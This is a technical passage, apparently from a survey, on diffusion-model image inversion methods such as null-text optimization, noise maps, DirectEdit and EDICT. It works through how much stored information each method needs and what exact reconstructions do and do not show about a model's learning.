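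The result doesn't show where the information used to reconstruct the picture was stored. The algorithm uses the same caption for the initial DDIM inversion and for the optimization, so the starting noise could have compensated for a wrong caption before the optimization began. The result also doesn't rule out a contribution from what the network learned about photographs in general, because the weights were the same in every run.

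Captions do matter for editing. Mokady and colleagues found that they could change the drawing on a shirt only if the original caption mentioned a shirt with a drawing, because their editing method relies on how strongly each word relates to each part of the picture. A successful edit is therefore better evidence of a link between words and content than the reconstruction is.

Another variant replaced the DDIM trajectory with a random pivot, made by mixing a single random noise array $\epsilon$ into the photograph's latent at every noise level, as in training. It began with a much larger error and converged more slowly, probably because a DDIM step from $z^*_t$ lands on $z^*_{t-1}$ only if the guided prediction equals $\epsilon$ exactly, which is the same as guessing the clean latent $z_0$ exactly. In Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the sampler's input at the first step contains the photograph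 at only about 7% of its full strength, so the first tuned embedding would have to supply nearly everything else.

With a DDIM pivot, each step needs a prediction that the network already makes for a neighbouring latent, so the embedding has to supply far less information. The difference in convergence is evidence that the starting noise found by DDIM inversion normally contains much of the information about the image.

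Mokady and colleagues also tried tuning the null embedding without a pivot, drawing fresh noise for every update. The reconstructions were worse than those from plain DDIM inversion. They suggest that the null embedding is too weak a control to map every noise array to one image.

A single embedding shared by all 50 steps has far fewer numbers than there are pivot equations. An update that helps one step can hurt the other 49, so Mokady and colleagues changed the order of the loops. The shared version makes one update at each step and then starts again from $z^*_T$, instead of finishing the updates for one step before moving to the next. It converged poorly over the range of the ablation and needed about 7,500 updates, or 150 passes through the sampler, for an accurate reconstruction.

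An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't need the other 49 embeddings, which make up 98% of the tuned numbers and mainly save time. But the shared embedding is still 3.6 times the size of the latent, so this result alone can't rule out that the embedding is storing the picture.

Sharing embeddings between photographs would be more informative. The Hugging Face code includes a function that fits one sequence of embeddings to two photographs, each with its own starting noise. Each step then has 32,768 equations, which one embedding of 59,136 numbers could in principle satisfy. Four photographs would give 65,536 equations, more than the embedding has numbers. If one sequence worked for many unrelated photographs, the details that distinguish them would have to come from their starting noises.

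### What the tuned embeddings have to correct

The pivots determine what the uncaptioned prediction has to be. Suppose the sampler has reached $z^*_t$ exactly. DDIM inversion moved from $z^*_{t-1}$ to $z^*_t$ using the prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z^*_{t-1},t,c)$, so the guided prediction must equal that to return to $z^*_{t-1}$. Writing $u_t$ for the uncaptioned prediction and solving for it gives

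$$u_t=\epsilon_\theta(z^*_t,t,c)+\frac{\epsilon_\theta(z^*_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z^*_{t-1},t,c)}{w-1}.$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z^*_t,t,c)$ is the ordinary captioned prediction. If the uncaptioned prediction equals it, guidance has no effect. The fraction corrects the error of DDIM inversion, which comes from the change in the prediction between neighbouring latents. At $w=7.5$, the fraction divides this change by 6.5.

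Replacing the null embedding with the caption's own embedding produces the captioned prediction without any optimization. Only the correction in the fraction and any drift left over from earlier steps require tuned numbers.

Miyake and colleagues prove a related result for an idealized model that has learned a single image perfectly. The prediction then doesn't change between neighbouring latents on the path, the fraction is zero, and null-text optimization reaches its target exactly when the captioned and uncaptioned predictions are equal. Real models don't satisfy this assumption, so the result explains the main effect but doesn't bound the rest.

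*ProxEdit* (Han, 2024) reaches the same solution by changing the targets. Running the sampler from $z^*_T$ without guidance produces latents that drift slightly away from the pivots. If these latents replace the pivots as targets, the caption's embedding solves null-text optimization exactly, because it reproduces unguided sampling.

### Negative-prompt inversion

Negative-prompt inversion uses this substitution. It runs DDIM inversion with the caption, then samples with the caption's embedding in both halves of the guidance formula. Reconstruction is then the same as sampling without guidance, whatever the value of $w$. The code consists of the starting noise and the caption, with no optimized numbers. To edit the image, the user puts a new caption in the conditional half and keeps the old one in the unconditional half, so guidance pushes the sample away from the old description and towards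 the new one.

Miyake and colleagues compared the methods on 100 COCO images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 sampling steps. LPIPS is a perceptual distance computed with a neural network, and a lower value means the two images are more alike.

| Method | Optimized numbers stored | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion, guided sampling | 0 | 14.05 | 0.528 | 5 s |
| Negative-prompt inversion | 0 | 23.38 | 0.160 | 5 s |
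| Null-text inversion | 2,956,800 | 26.11 | 0.075 | 130 s |

Cancelling guidance raises PSNR by 9.3 dB, which divides the squared pixel error by about 8.6. The tuned embeddings add 2.7 dB, or a further factor of 1.9. On these figures, null-text optimization works mostly by undoing guidance, and the starting noise holds most of the picture. For a typical image, the nearly three million tuned numbers in the code do not appear to simply store the photograph.

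The remaining 2.7 dB looks mostly like solver error. Wallace and colleagues found that unguided DDIM inversion at 50 steps had twice the error of the autoencoder alone, close to the factor of 1.9 here. The comparison is rough because they used no caption, a slightly older model and more images. There is stronger evidence in negative-prompt inversion, which came closer to null-text inversion as sampling steps rose from 50 to 500. At 500 steps the inversion took 46 seconds and still stored no optimized numbers, so extra computation could replace much of what the embeddings contribute.

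Negative-prompt inversion fails badly on some images, which the averages don't show. Miyake and colleagues show photographs in which it turned people into objects or different people, broke a duck into scattered pieces, and lost a ski pole. Null-text inversion reconstructed all of them with the same number of steps. They suggest that the autoencoder may cause the failures on people, but null-text inversion succeeded with the same kind of model, so the autoencoder can't be the whole explanation. More sampling steps improved the duck, which again suggests solver error. For images like these, tuning the embeddings produced a recognizable copy where negative-prompt inversion produced a bad one, so an auditor can't assume that the average applies.

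Miyake and colleagues also compared the tuned embeddings with caption embeddings. They averaged each embedding over its 77 positions to get 768 numbers, subtracted the mean of 25,014 COCO captions, and measured cosine similarity. As sampling went on, the tuned embeddings became positively similar to their own image's caption, while their similarity to other images' captions stayed around zero. The denoiser's predictions with the tuned embedding were closer to its predictions for the correct caption than to those for other captions, but the distance from the correct caption's predictions grew during sampling. Near the end, it exceeded the distance between the predictions for the correct caption and those for other captions.

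The cosine similarities support the idea that the embeddings act like the caption, but averaging over positions discards most of the array. An embedding could match the caption on average and still store details of the photograph in the differences between its positions. Miyake and colleagues argue that the late departure from the captioned prediction hardly affects the image because the sampler adds those predictions at a very small scale. This also needs checking, and an auditor can compute the scale, $s_t$ in the DDIM step above, for the noise schedule in use.

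Mokady and colleagues also tested the tuned embeddings in SDEdit, which adds noise to a photograph and then regenerates it with a new caption. Replacing the empty caption's embedding with the tuned ones kept the results much closer to the original over 100 examples, and in one of them it preserved a baby's identity. This result is harder to interpret. The embeddings may have carried details of the face, or they may have acted like the old caption, so that guidance changed only what differed between the two captions. Miyake and colleagues preserved details of the input in SDEdit by using the old caption's embedding without tuning, but they started from DDIM-inverted latents, which can carry those details themselves. Running SDEdit from the same fresh noise with the tuned embeddings and then with the old caption's embedding would separate the two explanations.

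A claim based on a null-text reconstruction should therefore come with a negative-prompt reconstruction of the same image. If the two are close, the claim can be based on the negative-prompt reconstruction instead, which lowers the ratio of stored numbers to latent values from 181.5 to 1. That rules out the tuned embeddings as an explanation for the copy, but not the starting noise, which can encode any picture by itself.

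### Null embeddings in later methods

In this method, null embeddings mostly cancel guidance, but they can also steer the content of a new image. Kim (2026) tunes the null embedding while generating an image from fresh noise, with no photograph to reconstruct, to raise the score that a reward function gives the image.

Reimann, Buchheim and Döllner (2026), in *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models*, adapt the idea to sliders for artistic style. They train an additional network $\epsilon_A$ that takes a setting $\lambda$, such as the width of outlines, and add

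$$w_2\bigl[\epsilon_A(\lambda=k)-\epsilon_A(\lambda=0)\bigr]$$

to the guided prediction. To edit a real photograph, they follow the pivot method but tune the embedding of the slider's zero setting at each step, leaving the empty caption's embedding alone. The tuned embedding affects the prediction with a factor of $-w_2$, so unlike a null-text embedding it still has an effect when its guidance scale is 1. An auditor has to work out this factor again for each new guidance formula.

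Reimann and colleagues also tried tuning both embeddings together. In the example they show, this reconstructed the image more accurately than tuning the slider's embedding alone. But when they then moved the slider, large unwanted structures appeared instead of the intended change in dark tones. The additional free parameters improved the reconstruction but worsened the model's own control over the image, and comparing reconstruction scores would have shown only the improvement.

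## Stored per-step noise maps

A stochastic sampler adds its noise maps directly to the latent, so someone who can choose the maps can make the sampler reproduce any picture, whatever denoiser it uses. The null embeddings in null-text optimization, by contrast, can change the image only through the denoiser.

### Solving a sampling step for its noise

At each step, the DDPM sampler computes a mean from the current latent and adds scaled noise:

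$$z_{t-1}=\mu_t(z_t)+\sigma_t n_t,\qquad \mu_t(z_t)=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

Here $n_t$ is the noise map, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much new noise enters. With $\sigma_t=0$ this is the DDIM step. In ordinary generation the sampler draws each $n_t$ at random. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues instead take a photograph's latent $z_0$, choose a sequence of noisier latents $z_1,\dots,z_T$, and solve each step for the map that connects two neighbours:

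$$n_t=\frac{z_{t-1}-\mu_t(z_t)}{\sigma_t}.$$

The code is $z_T$ and the maps. To regenerate the picture, the sampler starts at $z_T$. If it has reached $z_t$, its next step gives

$$\mu_t(z_t)+\sigma_t\,\frac{z_{t-1}-\mu_t(z_t)}{\sigma_t}=z_{t-1}.$$

By induction, the sampler passes through every latent in the sequence and ends at $z_0$. *Unifying Diffusion Models' Latent Space, with Applications to CycleDiffusion and Guidance* (Wu and De la Torre, 2022) contains the same proof for an earlier method of this kind.

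The two copies of $\mu_t(z_t)$ cancel whatever their value, so the proof requires only that the denoiser give the same output each time it gets the same input. A network with random weights also meets that requirement. The latents don't have to be plausible either. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues note that any sequence of latents with the real image as $z_0$ yields maps that reproduce it.

The user has to regenerate the image with the same caption, guidance scale and starting step as in the inversion. Rounding errors can also change the result. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues found that, at a guidance scale of 30, leaving out their rounding correction could produce a reconstruction whose PSNR against the corrected version was below 17 dB.

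The last step is often an exception to the proof. DDPM samplers commonly set $n_1$ to zero, so the inversion computes maps only for steps $T$ to 2. The sampler then reaches $z_1$ exactly but takes the final step without a correction. If $z_1$ is the photograph's latent with a little noise $\tilde\epsilon_1$ mixed in, and $\bar\alpha_0=1$, the remaining error is

$$r_1\,\bigl[\tilde\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\theta(z_1,1,c)\bigr].$$

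In Stable Diffusion's schedule, $r_1$ is a few hundredths, so a denoiser that always outputs zero would still return the photograph with faint noise.

### A one-dimensional example

Let the "image" be the single number 5, and choose $z_1=2$ and $z_2=-1$, with $\sigma=0.5$ at both steps. One denoiser gives the mean $\mu=0.9z$, and the other ignores its input and gives $\mu=0$.

| Mean | $n_2$ | First step, from −1 | $n_1$ | Second step, from 2 |
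|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu=0.9z$ | 5.8 | −0.9 + 2.9 = 2 | 6.4 | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 |
| $\mu=0$ | 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Both denoisers return 5, so the reconstruction can't be used to distinguish them. With $\mu=0$ the final map contains the whole image, so changing $n_2$ or the starting value would not change the result. Only the maps differ between the two models, so an auditor who wants to compare the models has to work out how many bits each set of maps would take to store.

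### Counting the maps

Wu and De la Torre give the code's size as $T+1$ times the image's, counting one starting array and $T$ maps. In a latent model, the latent replaces the image in this calculation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a latent of 16,384 numbers, so with 50 steps the code has 51×16,384 = 835,584 numbers, slightly more than the photograph's 786,432 pixel values. Setting the last map to zero removes one array.

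Null-text optimization stores about 3.6 times as many numbers as the noise maps do, but the noise maps control the latents more directly. The derivative of $z_{t-1}$ with respect to $n_t$ is $\sigma_t$ times the identity matrix, so each map can move the next latent in any direction in its 16,384-dimensional space.

Since $z_1,\dots,z_T$ can be chosen freely, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues draw several random sequences for one photograph. Each set of maps reconstructs the photograph perfectly but gives a different result when the caption changes.

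### Two ways to choose the latents

CycleDiffusion, Wu and De la Torre's editing method, draws the latents so that neighbours are related as they are in the model's own noising process. It adds noise to the photograph to get $z_T$, then draws each $z_{t-1}$ given both $z_t$ and the photograph. Let $\mu^*_t$ be the mean that the sampler would compute if the denoiser identified the noise in $z_t$ perfectly, and let $\xi_t$ be a new Gaussian draw. Then $z_{t-1}=\mu^*_t+\sigma_t\xi_t$, and the extracted map is

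$$n_t=\xi_t+\frac{\mu^*_t-\mu_t(z_t)}{\sigma_t}.$$

Each map is ordinary noise plus a correction for the denoiser's error, so the maps supply whatever the network fails to predict about the photograph. If the errors are small, the maps look like noise that the sampler could have drawn. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues checked this on 10 images with a captionless model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The maps' standard deviations, and the correlations between maps at neighbouring steps, were almost identical to those in regular sampling. But the model had generated those images, so an auditor should repeat the measurement on the photograph in question.

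The edit-friendly method of Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues makes each noisy latent with the same formula as in training, but mixes a separate, independent noise array $\tilde\epsilon_t$ into the photograph at every level. Neighbouring latents then lie further apart than in ordinary sampling, and the maps have to bridge the gap. Even with a perfect denoiser, each map would be

$$n_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\tilde\epsilon_{t-1}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\tilde\epsilon_t}{\sigma_t},$$

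which has variance $2(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})/\sigma_t^2-1$. If $\sigma_t^2$ is a tenth of $1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, the variance is 19, compared with 1 for the sampler's own noise. The array $\tilde\epsilon_t$ enters $n_t$ with a minus sign and $n_{t+1}$ with a plus sign, so neighbouring maps are negatively correlated.

Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues measured both effects with the ImageNet model and illustrated them with a two-dimensional toy model with 40 steps. In regular sampling, the angle between consecutive noise vectors was equally likely to take any value, while with edit-friendly maps the angles clustered around 180°.

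An ordinary run of the sampler would almost never produce edit-friendly maps, so they can't support the claim that the model would plausibly sample the photograph, however accurate the reconstruction. CycleDiffusion's maps could pass a check on their variance and correlations, but the exact reconstruction adds no evidence beyond that check, because it was guaranteed.

### Shifting the maps and changing the caption

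Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues describe the image as more strongly "imprinted" in edit-friendly maps. The difference appears when someone alters the code or the caption, not in how complete the copy is, because CycleDiffusion's maps reproduce the photograph just as exactly.

One experiment shifted all $T+1$ arrays sideways by up to 16 pixels and filled the gap at the edge with columns copied from elsewhere in the same array. Ideally, the generated picture would move by the same amount. The experiment compared the overlapping pixels for 25 images that the model had generated. Shifting the noise that had originally produced each image completely destroyed the picture's structure. CycleDiffusion's maps failed in the same way in the examples shown. Shifting the edit-friendly maps moved the picture with only minor damage.

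In ordinary sampling, the layout of a picture depends on how the network responds to one exact arrangement of noise. Edit-friendly maps determine the layout directly, so shifting the maps shifts the layout. CycleDiffusion's maps would also reconstruct a photograph the model had never seen, so their failure doesn't mean that the model had stored the picture.

Users can also recolour part of a photograph by editing the maps. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues take the difference between the desired colours and the denoiser's current estimate of the clean image, scale it by 0.05, and add it to the maps inside a mask over a range of steps. The output shows the new colours and keeps the original textures.

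Changing the caption while keeping the maps gives a similar contrast. With the original noise of a generated image, a new caption changed the layout. With edit-friendly maps, a black car became red and a yellow cat became a dog while the layout stayed the same. CycleDiffusion's maps didn't preserve the structure of these photographs. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues also compared the methods on 212 pairs of photographs and target captions. At equal scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a text, edits made with the edit-friendly maps had a much lower LPIPS distance from the original than CycleDiffusion's.

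In these edits, structure came from the stored starting latent as well as the maps. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues skipped the first 36 of 100 steps by default. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, the latent they started from contains the photograph at more than a third of its full strength. A test of what the maps contribute should start from the noisiest latent, or combine the same starting latent with new random maps.

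Another experiment roughly measures how much the maps contribute to fine detail. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues added their maps to Zero-Shot Image-to-Image Translation, an editing method that normally uses DDIM inversion. On 60 image-caption pairs, the LPIPS distance from the original fell from 0.35 to 0.27, while the share of edits in which CLIP detected the intended change stayed at 88%. The maps restored fur and flowers that had been blurred. The researchers also weakened the method's own attention control for this test, so the improvement depended less on it.

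Content that an edit leaves unchanged is poor evidence that a model links words to pictures. Wu and De la Torre give an upper bound on the difference between two images generated from the same code with different captions. The bound grows with the caption's effect on the mean at each step. If the denoiser ignored captions, that effect would be zero and the edit would return the original photograph. The dog's features in the edited image are better evidence, because the stored maps came from a photograph of a cat.

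The auditor should still ask how many edits the experimenter tried. In their text-editing test, Wu and De la Torre used CycleDiffusion to generate 540 candidates per image, with 15 random draws for each combination of six guidance scales and six starting steps. They then used a CLIP-based score to choose the best settings for each image.

### Storing the difference between two trajectories

Ju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Inversion*, present the plainest version of a stored correction, which they later renamed PnP Inversion. They run DDIM inversion and keep its latents $z^*_0,\dots,z^*_T$, the same pivot trajectory that null-text optimization uses. They then sample with guidance, and after each step they compute how far the sampler missed the pivot and add the difference back:

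$$o_{t-1}=z^*_{t-1}-\mathrm{DDIM}(z_t),\qquad z_{t-1}=\mathrm{DDIM}(z_t)+o_{t-1}=z^*_{t-1}.$$

This is the noise-map equation with $\sigma_t=1$ and a DDIM step as the mean. The network's output cancels again. The last difference brings the sampler to $z^*_0$, the photograph's own latent, so the reconstruction is a copy of a file the program already had. Storing the starting noise and 50 differences takes 835,584 numbers, as many as a set of noise maps.

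The copy is useful for editing because the program runs two samplers side by side. The first follows the original caption and receives the corrections. The second follows the new caption without corrections, but the editing method passes it information from the first run, such as attention maps. An auditor examining the edited image therefore has to count whatever information passes between the two runs.

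Ju and colleagues tested the method on PIE-Bench, their collection of 700 images with captions, requested edits and masks marking the region to change. With Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that shares attention maps, PSNR outside the mask was 17.87 dB for plain DDIM inversion, 27.03 dB for null-text optimization and 27.22 dB for the method with stored differences. The method with stored differences took 28 seconds per image, and null-text optimization took 148 seconds.

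Adding only 40% of each difference still raised PSNR to 26.65 dB, which is nearly all of the full correction's improvement over DDIM inversion. A high background score on an edited image is therefore weak evidence that the sampler followed the pivots accurately.

In another variant, Ju and colleagues also corrected the second sampler, using the difference computed under the new caption. Background preservation improved slightly, to 27.66 dB, but the CLIP score of the edited region fell from 22.10 to 20.27. Correcting the edit toward the stored trajectory suppressed the change that the new caption described.

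### Stored corrections in flow models

Newer image models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are flow models. Their networks predict a velocity that points from noise towards an image, and the sampler moves the latent a short distance along it at each step. Inverting them has the same problem as DDIM inversion, because each inversion step requires the velocity at a latent that is still unknown.

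*DirectEdit* (2026) gets around the problem by storing the change in the latent at every inversion step. With $t=0$ for the image, $h_t$ for the step size and $v_\theta$ for the velocity, the inversion computes

$$z_t=z_{t-1}-h_t\,v_\theta(z_{t-1}),\qquad \Delta_t=z_{t-1}-z_t,$$

and the sampler later takes the step

$$z_{t-1}=z_t+h_t\,v_\theta(z_t+\Delta_t).$$

Adding $\Delta_t$ gives the network exactly the input that it had during inversion. It returns the same velocity, and the sampler lands on the stored path. This too works for any network. In fact the stored changes contain the picture without one, because their sum telescopes:

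$$z_T+\Delta_T+\Delta_{T-1}+\dots+\Delta_1=z_0 .$$

Adding the list of changes to the starting noise recovers the image's latent. *DirectEdit* calls the reconstruction pass redundant when its only purpose is to extract features for an edit, and offers a variant that omits it. With 30 steps and a 512×512 image in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the starting noise and the changes together contain 31×65,536 = 2,031,616 numbers, or 2.6 times the number of pixel values.

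*DirectEdit* compares reconstructions on PIE-Bench using FLUX. The step error in the table is the mean squared difference between the sampler's latent and the inversion's latent after each step.

| Method | Restores the inversion path | PSNR (dB) | Average step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | – | 34.38 | – |
| Plain inversion | No | 14.59 | 1,177.7 |
| RFEdit, a higher-order solver | No | 21.92 | 231.7 |
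| Stepwise correction, as in Ju and colleagues | Yes | 34.38 | 0.2857 |
| FTEdit | Yes | 34.38 | 0.0881 |
| *DirectEdit* | Yes | 34.38 | 0.0006 |

The three methods that restore the inversion path match the autoencoder to the last printed digit, in PSNR and in the three other image measures that *DirectEdit* reports. Their step errors differ by a factor of several hundred, but the final scores do not reflect this difference. *DirectEdit* also applies the stepwise correction on top of its own method to remove small remaining errors. When a reconstruction matches the autoencoder's score this closely, an auditor should check whether the program put the original latent back. The 21.92 dB score is better evidence of what FLUX can do from starting noise and a caption, though a better solver might raise it.

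Noise maps also work in flow models. *Editable Noise Map Inversion* (2025) combines its maps with RF-Inversion, a flow inversion method, and reports much better reconstruction. The maps can store detail that RF-Inversion alone loses, so crediting the improvement to the flow model would require a separate test.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) applies the edit-friendly maps to a flow model to test image classifiers. It changes one feature of a photograph, such as hair colour, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. The edit is made to a 768-number summary of the photograph, which the flow model receives in place of a caption. When the inversion ran all the way to pure noise, the edit had little effect on the sampled image.

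In this model's schedule, $z=(1-t)z_0+t\epsilon$, so the noisiest latent, at $t=1$, contains nothing of the photograph. If the output still resembles the original after the summary has changed, the resemblance must come from the noise maps. Inverting only part of the way, or replacing the stored maps with new noise, gave the summary more influence but made the output less faithful to the photograph.

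Flow inversion doesn't have to store corrections. *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) defines the residual of a step as the difference between the latent the sampler produces from a candidate and the latent it should produce. The method then searches for a candidate that makes this difference zero. To the extent that the search succeeds, the step needs no stored correction, and the code contains only the starting noise and the caption.

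## Coupled trajectories in EDICT and its successors

EDICT, the method of Wallace and colleagues, runs two latents through a modified sampler in which every step has an exact inverse. It stores only the pair of arrays at the noisy end, whereas methods that use noise maps or stored differences reproduce a picture by recording a correction at every step.

### Affine coupling

The idea comes from normalizing flows, which are generative networks built entirely from invertible layers. An affine coupling layer splits its input into two halves, $u$ and $v$. It leaves $v$ alone and changes $u$ by a scale and a shift that it computes from $v$:

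$$u'=S(v)\,u+R(v),\qquad v'=v.$$

$S$ and $R$ can be any neural networks, because undoing the layer doesn't require inverting them. We recompute $S(v)$ and $R(v)$ from the unchanged half $v$ and solve $u=(u'-R(v))/S(v)$, which works as long as $S(v)$ is never zero.

A DDIM step almost has this form. The step is $z_{t-1}=m_tz_t-s_t\,\epsilon(z_t)$, where $m_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}$, $s_t$ is the scale from the null-text derivation, and $\epsilon$ is the denoiser's prediction with its caption and guidance. It differs only because the prediction depends on $z_t$, so EDICT computes the prediction from a second array instead.

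### EDICT's step and its inverse

Given a pair $(x_t,y_t)$, the sampler computes

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde x&=m_tx_t-s_t\,\epsilon(y_t), & \tilde y&=m_ty_t-s_t\,\epsilon(\tilde x),\\
x_{t-1}&=p\,\tilde x+(1-p)\,\tilde y, & y_{t-1}&=p\,\tilde y+(1-p)\,x_{t-1}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line couples the arrays. The second line mixes them, usually with $p=0.93$, to keep them close together. Inversion undoes the four operations in reverse order:

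$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde y&=\frac{y_{t-1}-(1-p)\,x_{t-1}}{p}, & \tilde x&=\frac{x_{t-1}-(1-p)\,\tilde y}{p},\\
y_t&=\frac{\tilde y+s_t\,\epsilon(\tilde x)}{m_t}, & x_t&=\frac{\tilde x+s_t\,\epsilon(y_t)}{m_t}.
\end{aligned}$$

Both directions call the denoiser on the same two inputs, $\tilde x$ and $y_t$, so its outputs are the same and cancel. The algebra requires a deterministic denoiser and nonzero $m_t$ and $p$, but does not depend on what the denoiser has learned. In exact arithmetic, the inverse is therefore exact for any network, caption and guidance scale, as long as both directions use the same ones.

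Ordinary generation draws one noise array and sets $x_T=y_T$. Inversion of a photograph sets $x_0=y_0=z_0$, the photograph's latent.

For a one-step example, let the "image" be the number 1, with $m=1.25$, $s=0.5$ and $p=0.93$. Inversion starts from the pair $(1,1)$, which mixing leaves unchanged. If the "denoiser" squares its input,

$$y_1=\frac{1+0.5\times1^2}{1.25}=1.2,\qquad x_1=\frac{1+0.5\times1.2^2}{1.25}=1.376.$$

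Generation then gives $\tilde x=1.25\times1.376-0.5\times1.2^2=1$ and $\tilde y=1.25\times1.2-0.5\times1^2=1$. Two other denoisers, one of which always outputs zero, return the image just as exactly:

| Denoiser output for input $u$ | $x_1$ | $y_1$ | Regenerated pair | Regenerated pair if $x_1$ replaces $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2$ | 1.376 | 1.2 | (1, 1) | (0.82, 1.38) |
| $3-u$ | 1.36 | 1.6 | (1, 1) | (0.86, 0.66) |
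| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

After this first step, $y_1$ is exactly what plain DDIM inversion would produce, and $x_1$ is what ReNoise would produce with one extra pass. The gap between them is

$$x_1-y_1=\frac{s_1}{m_1}\bigl[\epsilon(y_1)-\epsilon(z_0)\bigr],$$

which contains the same change in prediction that makes DDIM inversion inexact. EDICT keeps both estimates, and the sampler uses the difference between them to find its way back.

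### Counting the pair

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the pair $(x_T,y_T)$ contains 32,768 numbers, twice as many as a single latent. This is far fewer than the 835,584 in a set of noise maps or the nearly three million in null-text optimization.

The factor of two still overstates how freely the pair can vary. Every inversion starts from a pair of identical latents, and such pairs form a 16,384-dimensional set. If the denoiser is smooth, EDICT's map and its inverse are smooth too, so they preserve that dimension. The pairs produced by inverting photographs therefore lie in a 16,384-dimensional set inside a 32,768-dimensional space. In the squaring example, they lie on the curve traced by $y_1=(z+0.5z^2)/1.25$ and $x_1=(z+0.5y_1^2)/1.25$ as the image $z$ varies.

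Counting equations leads to the same conclusion. The stored pair has 32,768 numbers, and generation must return both $x_0$ and $y_0$ to the latent, which gives 32,768 equations. Exactly one pair satisfies them. EDICT is exact because its map is one-to-one, and it has no surplus fitted parameters in which an optimizer could store the picture.

This depends on starting both arrays from the same image, which the algebra does not enforce. Someone could start $x_0$ from one photograph and $y_0$ from an unrelated one, and in exact arithmetic the stored pair would return both. Checking the code that ran and decoding both outputs rules this out.

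### Testing whether one array is enough

The model's own samples start from pairs on the diagonal, the set where $x_T=y_T$. Inverting a photograph generally gives a pair off the diagonal. The diagonal and the set of pairs that photographs can reach each have 16,384 dimensions, and in a space of 32,768 dimensions, two such sets typically meet only at isolated points, as two curves in a plane do. With the squaring denoiser, only the images 0, 0.5 and −4.5 invert to pairs on the diagonal. The zero denoiser is a special case in which every image does.

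Wallace and colleagues report that the two arrays tend to separate slightly during inversion, which they attribute to changes in the prediction between steps and to undoing the mixing. EDICT outputs two latents, $x_0$ and $y_0$. If the user saved only $x_0$, then even for a picture that EDICT generated, starting inversion from two copies of $x_0$ can't recover the original noise pair unless $y_0$ was exactly equal to $x_0$.

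The claim that a photograph comes from a code the model would plausibly sample therefore needs a further test. One can replace $y_T$ with $x_T$, run the sampler with everything else unchanged, and measure how much PSNR falls. Neither array has priority, so the test also needs to be run with $x_T$ replaced by $y_T$. DDIM inversion at the same guidance scale and number of steps is a useful comparison.

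If the loss is small, the picture can be regenerated from 16,384 numbers and a caption, and the claim can be based on that shorter code, though the remaining array still has to look like a Gaussian draw. A large loss shows that the reconstruction needed the particular difference between the arrays, but not that the difference contains the picture, because the sampler may amplify any small change. A test for this is to add a random array with the same norm as $x_T-y_T$ to the original $y_T$, leaving $x_T$ unchanged, and see whether that degrades the reconstruction as much.

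Passing the diagonal test isn't evidence of learning either. The zero denoiser passes it perfectly, as the table's last column shows.

### What mixing does to small differences

Without mixing, the two arrays can drift apart over a typical 50-step run, and Wallace and colleagues show distorted, inconsistent pictures that result. Mixing pulls them together by a fixed factor. From the last two lines of the sampler's step,

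$$x_{t-1}-y_{t-1}=p\,(x_{t-1}-\tilde y)=p\,\bigl[p\,\tilde x+(1-p)\,\tilde y-\tilde y\bigr]=p^2(\tilde x-\tilde y).$$

Inversion has to undo this, so at each step it multiplies the difference by $1/p^2$. Over 50 steps at $p=0.93$, the mixing alone expands a difference by

$$0.93^{-100}\approx1{,}400 .$$

Wallace and colleagues give the combined factor as $0.93^{50}$, or about 1/38, counting one average per step, but their update contains two. They found $p$ between 0.9 and 0.97 generally effective for 50 steps. With both averages counted, the expansion is about 38,000 at $p = 0.9$ and about 20 at $p = 0.97$.

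The division by $m_t$ partly offsets the expansion. Over a full inversion in Stable Diffusion's schedule, it shrinks every difference to about 7%, so the net expansion is about 100-fold, before counting the denoiser's effect. Mixing alone would expand a half-precision rounding error of 0.0005 between the arrays to 0.7, and the division would reduce that to about 0.05. Double precision rounds by about $10^{-16}$, so the same expansion is harmless. This is why Wallace and colleagues convert all operations from half to double precision. They warn that repeated expansion of rounding errors can undo the theoretical guarantee when $p$ is too small.

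Rounding errors affect the recovered noise more than the reconstructed image, because inversion expands small differences and generation contracts them again. The image can therefore look perfect even when the recovered pair of noise latents is inaccurate. Anyone who compares pairs from different runs, or tests them for Gaussian statistics, should compute them in double precision.

### Reconstruction on COCO

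Wallace and colleagues also measured EDICT's mean squared error on the 5,000 COCO images from their DDIM inversion tests, with the same model and 50 steps.

| Method | No caption | Caption and full guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| EDICT | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| DDIM inversion | 0.030 | 0.418 |

The autoencoder uses no caption, so its two entries are the same. In the supplement, which gives more digits, EDICT and the autoencoder both score 0.015260 at 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, with and without captions.

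Matching the floor shows that EDICT recovered the latents and that double precision controlled the rounding. This is a good test of the software because a higher error would point to a bug or a lack of precision. But by the algebra, a network with random weights would get the same score, so the result can't measure what Stable Diffusion learned about the 5,000 photographs. Accurate reconstruction with a caption isn't evidence about the caption either. Full guidance ruins DDIM inversion but doesn't affect EDICT's score, because EDICT doesn't need the predictions to agree from one step to the next.

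### BDIA and BELM

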